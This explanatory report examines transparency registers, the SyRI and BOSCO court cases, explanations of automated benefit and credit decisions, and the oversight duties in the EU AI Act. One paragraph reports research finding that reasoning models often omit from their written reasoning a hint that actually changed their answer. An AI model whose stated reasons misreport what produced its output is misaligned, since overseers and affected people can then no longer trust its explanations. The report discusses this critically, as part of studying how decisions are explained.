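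By then departments had published records for every relevant tool they had identified as of March 2025. That target excluded their arm's-length bodies and depended on departments recognising their own tools. Police forces have no duty to publish records. In 2024 the department responsible for the standard held only two police records, according to DSIT's *Response* to a request, and neither covered the live facial recognition that London's police had used for years. Campaigners have tried to fill such gaps with their own register, which contained 55 tools as of 2025, according to Public Law Project's *Public law litigation in the automated state*. Nobody outside government can count the tools still missing, because the policy lets a body omit a tool whose existence is secret.

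The Dutch government opened its algorithm register in December 2022. It accepts descriptions from ministries, municipalities and other public bodies, including descriptions of simple rule-based software. The fields cover general information, responsible use (purpose, legal basis, human intervention, risks) and technical operation. At first there was no general legal duty to use the register, though ministries undertook to enter their most consequential algorithms by the end of 2025. By early 2025 it held several hundred descriptions, more than the British register held at the time. But in October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit had reported that 70 central government organisations were using or trying out 433 AI systems, and that only 5% of these were in the register.

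The EU's AI Act provides for a database of high-risk systems. Even when publication is compulsory, though, the public may learn little from it. Australian government agencies have had to publish statements about their use of AI since February 2025, but a year later many of these were hard to find or uninformative, according to the ADM+S Centre's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026).

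### SyRI: a model that the judges never saw

A register depends on the government's willingness to fill it in. In two European cases, campaigners went to court over systems that a government had declined to open to public scrutiny.

SyRI, short for "system risk indication", was a Dutch system for finding people who might be committing benefit, tax or labour fraud. Public bodies could ask the social affairs minister to approve a project, usually in a particular neighbourhood. An agency then combined their files on the residents, replaced names with codes and compared the data with a risk model. The law allowed 17 categories of data, including work, fines, taxes, housing, debts, education and health insurance. The agency decoded the records that matched and sent them to the ministry, which analysed them again and could issue a "risk report" marking someone as worth investigating. Nobody had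 to tell that person about the report, which could stay in a register for up to two years.

A coalition of civil rights groups sued the state, and the trade union federation FNV joined them. They argued that SyRI violated the right to private life by treating whole neighbourhoods as suspects on the basis of secret criteria. The state replied that it needed the system to fight fraud and that SyRI merely compared existing data using a simple decision tree, with no self-learning. The state would not disclose the risk model or its indicators, because people could adapt their behaviour to them, and it also withheld them from the court.

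In its ruling of 5 February 2020, the District Court of The Hague accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that new technology could serve it. It also held that a risk report significantly affects a person's private life, even though it is not a decision with legal consequences. The court struck down the law because of the secrecy around SyRI. The judges could not check the state's claim about the decision tree, and the people concerned could not defend themselves against a report they did not know about. The state had used SyRI only in so-called problem neighbourhoods, and without the model the court could not tell whether safeguards against discrimination were adequate. No independent body checked beforehand whether each project was proportionate.

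The court declared that the legislation had no binding effect because it failed to strike the fair balance that Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires. The government did not appeal. The court did not order the state to publish the model, so the claimants ended the system without learning how it had worked.

### BOSCO: seven years for the source code

In Spain, households on low incomes and some other groups can get a discount on their electricity bills. They apply to their supplier, which enters their details into BOSCO, a government-owned program. BOSCO checks public databases and indicates whether the applicant qualifies.

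Civio, a foundation that campaigns for open government, had built an online tool that helped people check whether they qualified for the discount. It came to believe that BOSCO was rejecting eligible applicants. In 2018 it asked the ministry for the system's technical specification, test results and source code. In 2019 Spain's transparency council ordered the ministry to release the specification and test results but not the code, which it considered protected as intellectual property.

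Civio went to court to get the code released and lost twice, in 2021 and 2024. The government argued that the code was its intellectual property and that releasing it would expose weaknesses in a program connected to sensitive personal data. The first court added that the lawfulness of a refusal depends on the legislation, not the software, and that a rejected applicant could challenge the refusal itself. That argument has some force for one applicant, but less if the program misapplies the law to thousands of people, most of whom will never sue.

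The Supreme Court overturned both rulings on 11 September 2025 and recognised Civio's right to the source code. It treated access to public information as a right citizens can enforce, which matters more when software helps determine who receives social support. The court held that intellectual property had to be balanced against this right, and gave it little weight for a program the state had made to carry out a public function. It did not think the security risks justified a complete refusal, and reasoned that outside scrutiny can also help make code safer.

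### Testing the reasons for secrecy

Maxwell and Tomlinson, who write on public law, give three possible reasons why British authorities disclose so little: fear that people will get round government programmes, fear of harming suppliers' commercial interests, and poor record-keeping. Poor record-keeping explains the secrecy but doesn't justify it. Governments also often cite security.

**Trade secrets.** A supplier has a real interest in hiding its method, because a competitor could copy it. But competitors gain little from learning what a benefits model is for or how often it is wrong. The argument for trade secrecy also fails when the state built the software itself, as with DWP's Advances model. Where there is an outside supplier, the UK policy expects it to be comfortable with the standard, and tells buyers to make this clear in the tender.

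**Security.** Since the nineteenth century, cryptographers have worked on the principle that a system should stay safe even if an attacker knows everything about it except the key. An agency can publish code without the passwords or personal data. Older programs, written by people who never expected outsiders to read them, may well contain flaws, which is a good reason to spend a few months fixing them before release. National security claims are harder for outsiders to test. Open Rights Group's *New report*, a 2026 statement by a British campaign group, criticises officials for routinely citing national security to refuse requests about AI in the immigration system. Some of that software guards the border against unknown threats, but some summarises asylum interviews, and a description of that seems unlikely to help an enemy.

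**Gaming** is the most serious of the reasons. UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* reports that Britain's National Audit Office accepts that DWP has to balance transparency against tipping off fraudsters. Whether disclosure helps fraudsters depends on what they could change in response. Suppose the benefits agency's model gives higher scores to claims filed after midnight. If the agency published this, fraudsters would file during the day, and the model would lose a useful signal. If it published that a mismatch with tax records raises the score, the obvious response would be to declare the right income, which is what the agency wants. The risk was even lower for BOSCO, because the conditions for the discount were already in the law.

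The gaming argument also justifies less secrecy than governments use it to defend. It might be a reason to hide SyRI's indicators from the residents of a neighbourhood, but the state also withheld them from judges, who could have read them in confidence. Secrecy also makes it harder for honest claimants to correct mistakes in their files.

### Who gets to see how much

An organisation with a good reason to withhold some details can usually publish the rest. The UK policy makes partial disclosure the normal response to sensitive details. For example, a department can describe the type of data instead of naming each source. It should omit a whole record only when it could not even confirm that the tool exists.

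DWP's record for the Advances model is an example of partial disclosure. It explains the purpose, the type of model and the human role. A member of staff reviews each flagged request without seeing a score or knowing that the model sent it, and randomly chosen requests are mixed in. This should reduce the score's influence on the reviewer's judgement, but it also means that the reviewer cannot tell the claimant why the request was selected. In 17 other fields DWP wrote only that it was withholding the information under section 31 of the Freedom of Information Act, which protects law enforcement. The withheld information includes the data sets, how DWP cleaned them, and how often it uses the tool. It is strange to withhold the frequency of use, since the same record mentions 1.4 million advances a year, and Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*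 puts the number of people profiled at around a million.

Disclosure to a trusted body can reveal more than disclosure to the public. During discussions that included a site visit, DWP showed data on the model to the watchdog for EU citizens' rights in the UK. IMA (2026) reports that this satisfied the watchdog that the model does not use nationality or anything similar as a risk factor. A claimant could not have established that from the public record. But a trusted body checks what its remit covers. The National Audit Office had found some evidence of bias towards older claimants in DWP's use of machine learning, which an assurance about nationality does not address. As with any confidential audit, the public also has to trust the body's findings without being able to check them.

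Full publication removes the need for that trust, because anyone with the skill can check. In *Reclaiming transparency*, Busuioc, Curtin and Almada (2022) make this argument against the trend of explaining AI instead of disclosing it. Someone who explains a secret system chooses what to tell, and nobody can check the account. Releasing the documents gives up control over what others find in them. They concede that raw material is harder for ordinary people to use. The benefits agency should probably publish a plain summary together with the documents behind it, and reserve for a regulator whatever would really help fraudsters.

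### Reasons as well as documents

The principle of publicity, an idea from democratic theory, requires public authorities to give reasons that connect a decision to the law and to the facts of the case. Those reasons must be accessible to the person affected and to others with a stake in the matter. An agency could publish every document it has without meeting these requirements, because claimants might still not know why it treats people as it does.

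The philosopher Thomas Christiano grounds the demand for openness in equality. People disagree about justice and are biased towards their own interests, so institutions must treat them as equals in a way they can see if they make a reasonable effort. This does not require total openness, since a court can hear a child's case in private and still apply rules that everyone can see are fair.

BOSCO can in principle meet the first requirement, because its rules are supposed to be the conditions in the law, and the source code lets somebody check whether they are. A fraud score meets it less easily. The benefits agency's model gives a claim a score of 0.74 because it resembles other people's past claims that turned out badly, and no legislature has decided that this resemblance is a ground for losing money. Publishing the model would make the statistics accessible but would not make them a legal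 reason. The agency could comply by using the score only to choose which files to read, and by suspending payment only for a reason that a caseworker finds in the file and can state to the claimant.

Human officials also hide their motives, sometimes from themselves, so the fair comparison is with the procedure that the software replaced. The claimant has lost something if caseworkers used to give proper reasons, but perhaps not if they used to approve or refuse claims on a hunch.

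### Seeing a system and holding it to account

*Seeing without Knowing* (2018), by Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, is the best-known critique of transparency in this field. They question the assumption that seeing inside a system gives people the knowledge and power to govern it. Of the ten limits of transparency they describe, several apply directly to registers and source code. Disclosure achieves little if nobody has the power to act on it. An organisation can bury the important facts in a mass of trivial ones. Publication can shift the work of oversight onto individuals, who are expected to find, understand and act on the information. Systems also change, so a description that was accurate when published can be wrong a month later.

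What the public learns about a system can go out of date. Public Law Project's *Legal action launched over sham marriage screening algorithm* describes a British Home Office tool that sorts couples who plan to marry into "pass" and "fail". Couples who fail face an investigation into whether the marriage is a sham. Public Law Project's lawyers spent a long time finding out how the tool worked, but an internal change at the Home Office then outdated some of what they had learned, according to Legal Action Group's *Automated decision making risks to fairness*.

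Ananny and Crawford therefore want people to look inside a system and also at how the software, staff, institutions and people affected act on one another. For the benefits agency, that means asking who chose the threshold and what happens to a family in the weeks after a suspension, neither of which is in the code.

Busuioc and colleagues reply to part of this. They argue that if the facts come out and nothing happens, the fault lies with the courts, parliaments and other forums that should have acted, and the remedy is to strengthen those forums. Citizens also need not do all the work themselves, because journalists and campaigners can raise the alarm for them. The reply is persuasive about individuals, and Civio is a good example, but it is a weaker answer to the point about power because strengthening a forum is much harder than publishing a file.

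The Dutch judges never saw SyRI's model, but they had the authority to strike down the law behind the system, and they counted the state's refusal to disclose the model against the state. Civio won the right to inspect BOSCO's code, but the judgment did not give a discount to the households that the program had wrongly turned down. Those households still need someone to find the errors in the code and a ministry willing to correct them.

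## How a decision is explained to the person it affects

A household that BOSCO wrongly turns down for the electricity discount wants to know why, and is unlikely to read the program's source code. An organisation can answer truthfully in at least three ways: it can state the rule it applied, name the factors that mattered most, or say what would have changed the result.

### Three answers from a simple formula

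Suppose the benefits agency replaces its model with a formula that anyone can work out on paper:

score = 0.2 + 0.15 × late reports + 0.1 × address changes

The agency counts late income reports and address changes over the past year, and it still suspends payment at a score of 0.7. A claimant with three late reports and one address change scores 0.2 + 0.45 + 0.1 = 0.75, so the agency suspends their payment.

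When the agency explains a decision by giving the rule, it prints the formula, the cut-off and the claimant's figures. The claimant can redo the calculation and check each figure against their own papers. This explanation shows the full calculation, but not why the agency treats a house move as a sign of fraud.

If the agency names the factors that weighed most, it will probably say that the late reports added 0.45 and the address change only 0.1. That compares the claimant with somebody who always reports on time and never moves. Suppose the average claimant has 2.5 late reports and 0.1 address changes. Compared with that average, this claimant's late reports add 0.075 and the address change 0.09, so the address change weighs more. Both rankings are correct, and the agency should state in the letter which comparison it used.

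The agency recalculates the score with different inputs to show the claimant what would have changed the result. The score would have been 0.60 with one fewer late report or 0.65 with one fewer address change, and either would have kept the payment going. The claimant can understand this without seeing the formula.

### Three answers from a complex model

A machine-learning model can have millions of parameters, and a claimant would learn nothing from reading them. The agency can still state the cut-off, but that is the least informative part of the rule.

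The agency also can't read each factor's weight directly from a complex model, because the effect of one input may depend on another. It has to change inputs and see how the score changes. Suppose the model adds 0.3 only when a claimant has both a late report and a recent move. Removing either one removes the whole 0.3, so each seems responsible for all of it. A common technique splits the joint effect equally, crediting each input with 0.15. This convention is reasonable, but another could rank the factors differently. The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, asks organisations to consider whether their explanation tools can give accurate information about a complex system's logic.

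Finding out what would have changed the result is often easier. Software submits altered copies of the claim until one is approved. The software doesn't need access to the model's inner workings, so a provider can keep its method secret.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the decision to come out otherwise. Let x be the claimant's case and f(x) its score. The explanation rests on x′, the nearest case to x that gets the desired result:

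x′ = the case z with the smallest distance d(x, z) for which f(z) < 0.7

The letter then tells the claimant how x′ differs from x.

The system's designers have to decide what "nearest" means. If d counts events, removing one late report and removing one address change are equally large changes, so the formula has two answers. The designers might instead divide each change by how much claimants typically differ. If claimants typically differ by two late reports but only half an address change, removing one late report is half a typical difference and removing one address change is two typical differences, so the late report is nearer. If the designers prefer the smallest change in the score, they will pick the address change, which lowers the score by 0.10, while the late report lowers it by 0.15.

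The claimant who receives the letter about late reports will probably try to report on time. The one who receives the letter about address changes may turn down a better flat, or stay in a home they ought to leave. If the "move" was really a clerk correcting a misspelt street name, only the letter about address changes would alert the claimant to the mistake. It could also prompt the claimant to ask why moving house counts against anyone, whereas the letter about late reports makes the suspension look like the claimant's own fault. An agency that wants few complaints therefore has a reason to prefer the letter about late reports.

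If a model has two inputs, the agency can easily list both. A model with 200 inputs may have thousands of small combinations of changes that would reverse a decision, and somebody has to select a few. Pamuk writes in *Beyond Transparency* that existing methods typically produce only a few counterfactuals, and that some of the best are designed to give just one.

A useful counterfactual also has to concern something the person can change, so it should not recommend a different gender or race. This restriction is sensible for advice, but if a model penalised foreign nationality, an explanation limited to changeable inputs would omit it.

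### Individual aims and collective scrutiny

Defenders of counterfactual explanations argue that such explanations give people "recourse", a way to get a better result next time. Someone refused a residence permit might learn how much money they need in the bank. People who know what an opaque bureaucracy will accept can plan their lives around it.

Pamuk, a political theorist at Oxford, agrees that a correct counterfactual helps people get what they want, but argues that it also gives the state more power over them. The recipient cannot judge whether the decision procedure is reliable and has to take the advice on authority. Pamuk imagines a child protection system that tells parents what they must do to keep their child. The advice might range from attending appointments to quitting alcohol or moving house. Parents would have little choice but to comply, even if they could not see what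 the change had to do with their child's safety.

Human social workers set such conditions too. Pamuk replies that parents can argue with a person, and that a person's conditions are more likely to make sense to them. When people follow an algorithm's advice, they make its predictions more accurate, and the system becomes harder to reform.

Counterfactuals help even less with collective scrutiny, because they locate the cause of a refusal in the individual. In 2025 the US State Department began using AI to review foreign students' social media posts for support for terrorist groups. Pamuk cites a report of 1,400 visa revocations in the first month and a half. A student could learn from a counterfactual which post to avoid next time, but it would not help the public decide whether the government's definition of support was defensible. Pamuk therefore proposes "system-level justifications",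 which give reasons for how a system distributes benefits and burdens across the population, in terms the public can understand and according to standards set through politics.

Claimants can recover some of this by pooling their letters. If 200 of 500 letters mention address changes, a claimants' association has grounds to campaign on the issue. But the letters contain only what the agency chose to mention, so the association also needs the published information about the whole system. That information won't help a claimant whose rent is due on Friday, however, so the agency owes claimants an explanation of their own cases as well as owing the public a justification of the system.

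### Whether accuracy is enough

Some philosophers argue that an accurate system needs no explanation. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) sets out three versions of this argument and replies to them.

Alex London draws his argument from medicine, where doctors have often used effective treatments without knowing why they work. If an explainable system misses more diseases than an opaque one, insisting on explanations harms patients. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma hold that people may trust a system's results if a reliable process produced them. By their standard, a system that inferred criminality from photographs of faces would be unreliable even if it tested well, because experts know that faces are not a sound indicator of criminality. Maya Krishnan adds that an auditor can detect discrimination without explaining the model, by comparing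 outcomes across groups.

Buijsman accepts, for the sake of argument, that only outcomes matter, but replies that accurate software does not guarantee accurate final decisions. In one experiment he describes, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were right 55.5% of the time alone and 53.9% with the help of a system that was 86% accurate, because they usually kept their own answer when it differed from the system's. In another, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 candidates. Those with an 85% accurate system did worse than those with a 75% accurate one and put in less effort.

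These experiments show that accurate software can fail to improve decisions, but they do not show that explanations would have helped. Green's review of oversight policies cited experiments in which explanations increased people's trust in wrong recommendations. Buijsman concedes that the explanations available for today's systems typically fall short of their goals.

Buijsman's argument about improvement over time seems stronger. Explanations help people find out what went wrong and change the right part of the process. Suppose an opaque model wrongly suspends 200 claimants and 20 win an appeal, leaving 180 errors uncorrected. A simpler model wrongly suspends 250, but its letters give usable reasons and 100 claimants get the mistake fixed, leaving only 150 despite the model's lower accuracy. If the letters had helped only 50 claimants, 200 errors would have remained, more than with the opaque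 model. The dispute therefore depends partly on how many errors people can correct once they know the reason, which organisations could measure. It also depends on whether a simpler model is less accurate, and Buijsman cites several studies that found no clear trade-off.

In Buijsman's view, organisations need not give up opaque systems as long as somebody can explain the final decision. The arrangement that satisfies the principle of publicity would therefore satisfy him too, because the score only selects files and a caseworker finds the reason for the decision in them.

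### What people understand, and what they ask

Both sides of this dispute tend to assume that people understand the explanations they are given. Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, using an algorithm built for Austria's public employment service, which piloted it in 2018 but never put it into regular use.

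The algorithm compares a job-seeker's age, gender, education and other attributes with those of a standard group, young men with secondary schooling. It gives each attribute a weight, adds the weights and converts the total into a percentage chance of finding work. It does this once for the next seven months and once for the next two years. Simple rules then sort people into groups with high, medium and low chances, and an employee confirms or corrects the result. People in the high group would get less support, and those in the low group would be referred to another facility.

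Thirty participants received the same information about the algorithm, ten as text, ten in conversation with a researcher and ten through an interactive web page. They then judged the fairness of three example decisions and explained in their own words how the algorithm would treat another job-seeker. The researchers looked for six signs of understanding, such as applying the information, empathising with others and reflecting on one's own beliefs.

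All 30 participants could give at least a basic view of the algorithm's fairness, though some views were much more detailed. No participant showed all six signs of understanding. Those who read the text had the most trouble. One of them, a car mechanic, said he found it easier when someone explained things and he could ask questions. Those in the conversation group spoke more and raised deeper questions, such as where discrimination begins. Some participants understood the algorithm fairly well but denied that a calculation could be fair or unfair.

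The comparison between formats is weak evidence. Six of the ten people in the conversation group were looking for work or had jobs in employment services, compared with one of the ten in the text group, so the conversation group may simply have had more to say. Participants also had to work from memory, whereas a claimant can keep the letter. Relying on memory especially affected those with less education, and 22 of the 30 participants had university degrees.

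In a later study, *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) let people ask their own questions. They interviewed 24 people with little or no experience of AI. Half considered the employment algorithm, and half considered a wristband that detects when an elderly person falls and records their sleep and movements. Participants had to vote on whether to adopt the system and could question a researcher for 15 minutes beforehand. They then had another 15 minutes with a list of questions compiled from AI practitioners.

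| Topic | Questions asked | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| How the system works | 187 | Which attributes does it consider, and what mistakes does it make? |
| How people will use it | 89 | How will it affect the conversation between consultant and job-seeker? |
| Its background | 69 | Why does the employment service want it? |
| Its data | 43 | Where do the data come from, and are they safe? |

Participants asked so many technical questions partly because of the method. Many of these questions came up only after participants had seen the practitioners' list, and nobody asked how reliable the predictions were before then. Participants asked about intention mostly in relation to the employment algorithm. When they thought a system was risky, they were particularly interested in why it existed, which neither a formula nor a counterfactual explains.

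Participants generally became more confident in their decision after the explanations, but some felt their understanding was incomplete and could not tell what was missing. This is a problem for any organisation that explains decisions only on request. A claimant who doesn't know what to ask may need suggested questions as much as answers.

Only six questions were about how the system would treat a particular case, and three of those were about the participant's own case. The participants were voting on a policy and had not been refused anything, so the low number does not show that people lack interest in individual explanations. People who have just lost a benefit might ask very different questions. Neither study tested whether an explanation helps someone spot an error in their own file.

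### Whether the explanation gives the real reason

People can also fully understand an explanation that is false. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. When she asked how it had reached that result, the agency told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally, and sent her a score that indicated very good credit. The Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) recounts that the Vienna court handling her case saw clear signs that this information was false.

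The Vienna court appointed an expert, who said the woman would need the data about her, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The expert said the company should also list scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. If people with similar data had received very different scores, she would have had reason to doubt the explanation.

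An auditor with access to the model can test the explanation more directly. If the benefits agency's letter gives the address change as the reason for the decision, the auditor can remove the change from a copy of the claim and rerun the same version of the model. A score of 0.65 would confirm that reason.

An explanation can pass this test and still omit a factor that changed the decision. Suppose the agency's formula secretly adds 0.1 for everyone in one district. A claimant there with two late reports and one address change scores 0.70 and loses payment. The letter says that one fewer late report would have prevented this, which is true because the score would have been 0.55. But the claimant would also have kept the payment by living outside the district. The auditor has to test inputs that the letter does not mention to discover this.

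Language models make false explanations more likely to go unnoticed, because they write fluent reasons for almost any conclusion. When a model both decides a claim and explains the decision, the explanation may not describe what produced the result. Researchers at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%. These percentages are weak evidence about a current system that decides benefit claims, because much newer models have replaced both and the test used quiz questions. An agency would have to test its own system, repeating each test several times because a language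 model can answer the same question differently each time.

Caseworkers also give reasons that did not influence their decisions, and nobody can rerun a caseworker's decision with one fact removed. An organisation that logs its software's inputs and versions can check the software's explanations more thoroughly than those of its staff.

### The right to an explanation in EU law

The Austrian case concerned Article 15(1)(h) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to find out whether an organisation makes automated decisions about them. It also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the significance and expected consequences of those decisions. The right is tied to the rules on solely automated decisions in Article 22. Lawyers had long disagreed about whether it covered the reasons for a particular decision or just a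 general description of the system.

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held on 27 February 2025 that a person affected by an automated decision has a genuine right to an explanation of how the decision mechanism worked and of its result. The organisation must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step meets that standard. If Dun & Bradstreet's real assessment differed from the one it had sent the customer, it also had to explain the difference.

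The Court did not make the expert's list a general requirement. It suggested that the Vienna court might accept an explanation of how far a change in the personal data would have changed the result. In the legal commentary *Right to explanation*, Radtke reads this as approval of counterfactuals and expects them to be useful beyond credit scoring. A single counterfactual would be a risky way to comply, though. According to the Court of Justice's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), people must be able to understand which of their data the organisation used and how. A letter that mentions only the late reports would not tell the claimant that the agency had also counted address changes.

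Dun & Bradstreet had relied on trade secrecy. The Court held that a company with such an objection must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. This procedure also helps expose false explanations, because the authority or court can compare what the company told the customer with what the company actually did. Austrian law had generally excluded access that would compromise a business secret, and the Court found that incompatible with the GDPR. In March 2025 Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade association for financial service providers about the ruling.

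The AI Act separately gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. According to *Article 86*, as published online by the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, the right applies when a deployer makes a decision based on a high-risk system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

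Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right. Radtke concludes that Article 86 adds less because the Court reads the GDPR broadly, and sees its main value in the duty to explain the system's role. That duty could matter a good deal at the benefits agency, where a claimant might learn that the software had flagged the file and that a caseworker had confirmed the suspension within seconds. Article 86 also covers decisions taken "on the basis of" a system's output, even if they are not fully automated.

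It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. Under *Article 113* of the Act, as amended in July 2026, most of the law has applied since 2 August 2026, including the chapter that contains Article 86. But the amendment postponed some rules, including those that classify uses such as credit scoring as high-risk. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the requirements on these systems. A deployer could argue that until then it has no high-risk system to explain.

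### Contesting the decision

The Court of Justice said the main purpose of an explanation under the GDPR is to let people express their point of view and contest the decision. The information they need to do that depends on what they think went wrong.

| The claimant's objection | What they need to know | Result if they succeed |
|---|---|---|
| A recorded fact is wrong: the "move" was a corrected street name | The data the agency used about them | The score falls to 0.65 and payment resumes |
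| The agency misapplied its rule: one "late" report arrived on time | The rule, including its deadlines | The score falls to 0.60 and payment resumes |
| There was a good reason: the claimant was in hospital | The factors that weighed most, and who can make an exception | A caseworker overrides the score |
| The rule is unjustified: moving house is not evidence of fraud | The rule and the agency's grounds for it | The agency or a court changes the formula for everyone |

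A counterfactual about late reports would help with the second and third objections, but the claimant might never think of the others. The ICO's guidance is broader. It recommends that organisations consider explaining the data and the reasoning, whether the person received equal treatment, and who was responsible at each stage. They should also say whom to contact for a human review, how long it will take and what the reviewer will consider.

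A person who contests a decision challenges the decision itself, whereas recourse takes it as correct and tells the person to change. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, treat contestability as broader than either recourse or an appeal against faulty data, because it also requires a way to lodge a challenge and a process for reviewing it. They analysed 65 responses to an Australian government proposal that made contestability a principle of AI ethics. Respondents disagreed about exactly what contestability is, but they saw it as a way to protect individuals and wanted the processes for contesting automated decisions to be the same as those for human decisions. Most responses came from academics and companies, so they are weak evidence of what people who have lost a benefit would want.

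The GDPR gives people a right to contest certain automated decisions but does not specify how the review should work. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation, proposes a clearer procedure for the AI Act. Deployers would explain significant decisions without being asked, and would have to promptly give reasons for any refusal. If the explanation suggested a breach of the Act, the person could complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85.

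BEUC wants explanations to be detailed enough to reveal breaches such as biased data or ineffective human oversight. This may be more than Article 86 requires, since it mentions only the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A letter explaining one decision could show that nobody had opened the claimant's file, but it would probably not reveal that the training data under-represented seasonal workers, so the authority that receives the complaint would have to investigate the data.

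Even a good explanation is of little use without a working appeal procedure. Lyons and colleagues cite a survey of 519 social media users about content moderation, which platforms carry out with both software and staff. Some platforms offered no review. Many of the 230 users who appealed had difficulties, including missing instructions on how to start and appeals that the platform never answered.

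## What the law requires of human oversight

Two EU laws determine most of what a human has to do in an automated decision. The AI Act requires providers and deployers of high-risk systems to ensure that a person can monitor the system and intervene. The GDPR restricts important decisions made without human involvement. Both laws contain some duties that make a system more controllable and others that make it more open, but the two kinds rarely appear in the same article.

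### Article 14 item by item

The AI Act's list of high-risk uses of software includes hiring, credit scoring, and decisions to grant, reduce or revoke public benefits, so it covers the hypothetical benefits agency's software.

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider can build measures into the software, such as an override button, or specify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as a second reading of certain files. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the text with its 2026 changes, lists five things the overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

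Overseers must be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and to monitor it well enough to detect and address anomalies. A caseworker would need to know, for example, that the model handles seasonal work poorly. But a caseworker who sees one file at a time won't notice that an update has raised the year's suspensions from 1,000 to 1,300, so someone at the agency probably has to see the totals too.

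They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, especially if the software makes recommendations and a person decides. This is the weakest of the five items, since a provider could argue that a warning on the screen is enough. Being aware of the bias does not necessarily prevent it, and Green's review found that even explicit instructions to verify a system's output do not eliminate over-reliance.

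The third item is the ability to interpret the output correctly. A caseworker might read a score of 0.74 as a 74% chance of fraud, when it may only mean that the claim ranks higher than most others. The provider has to prevent that misreading, using the available interpretation tools and methods.

Overseers must then be able to act on what they understand, by deciding in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Reversing matters most at the benefits agency, because the software has often stopped the payment before a caseworker opens the file.

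Finally, they must be able to intervene in the system's operation or halt it "in a safe state" with a stop button or something similar. The article does not specify whether that state must also be safe for claimants whose payments the software has already stopped.

Article 14 therefore covers the smallest and largest modifications an agency might want to make, since an overseer can change one decision or stop the whole system. Raising the cut-off from 0.7 to 0.8 might count as intervening in the system's operation, but the article does not clearly oblige the provider to give the agency that setting. An overseer cannot retrain the model. Other articles deal with faulty models. Article 20, for example, requires a provider with reason to think that its system breaches the Act to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it.

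The article also does not require anyone to use the oversight abilities it guarantees. If a caseworker confirms all 1,000 suspensions without opening a file, that does not prove the provider broke Article 14, as long as the software would have let the caseworker do otherwise. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition, where a deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

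### The duties around Article 14

Other articles cover the evidence and staff that overseers need. *Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The recorded events must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and help the provider and the deployer monitor the system. The draft standard on logging would specify the details.

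Under *Article 13*, in the European Commission's edition, the provider must also supply instructions for use. These cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, the circumstances in which it may perform worse, the oversight measures and, where relevant, how to collect and interpret the logs. When appropriate, they also state how well the system performs for particular groups. The benefits agency should learn about the problem with seasonal workers from these instructions. The article requires the instructions to be comprehensible to deployers and does not mention claimants.

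The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's own duties. The agency must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. This partly closes the gap in Article 14, because a caseworker with ten seconds per file arguably lacks support. The agency must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk as the Act defines it, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use. It must keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. The period must also suit the system's purpose, which is an argument for keeping benefit records longer.

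Article 26 includes two duties to inform people outside the oversight process. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. Deployers must also tell people if a system on the Act's list makes or helps make decisions about them. Deployers need only disclose that the system is in use, so a claimant learns that software was involved but not how it processed their file.

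| Duty in the AI Act | Audit | Modification | Access for non-experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14: understand and monitor | Yes, by the overseer | No | Only for the overseer |
| Article 14: stay aware of automation bias | Makes a check more critical | Makes an override more likely | No |
| Article 14: interpret the output | Helps the overseer check it | No | Only for the overseer |
| Article 14: disregard, override or reverse | No | Yes, of one decision | No |
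| Article 14: intervene or stop | No | Yes, of the running system | No |
| Article 12: automatic logs | Yes | No | No |
| Article 13: instructions for use | Yes, by the deployer | Describes the means | Only through the public database |
| Article 26: competent overseers with authority | Yes | Yes | No |
| Article 26: monitoring and suspension | Yes | Yes, by suspending use | No |
| Article 26: notice to workers and affected people | No | No | Yes, to the fact of use |
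| Articles 49 and 71: registration | Helps outside auditors find systems | No | Yes, to a general description |
| Article 86: explanation of a decision | No | No | Yes, to the system's role and the main elements |

Article 14 serves the overseer, who may be a caseworker with no more technical training than a claimant. The duty to make the output interpretable therefore gives one kind of layperson access to the basis of a decision, but it does not require the caseworker to pass anything on. A provider could satisfy all five items even if the public did not know the system existed.

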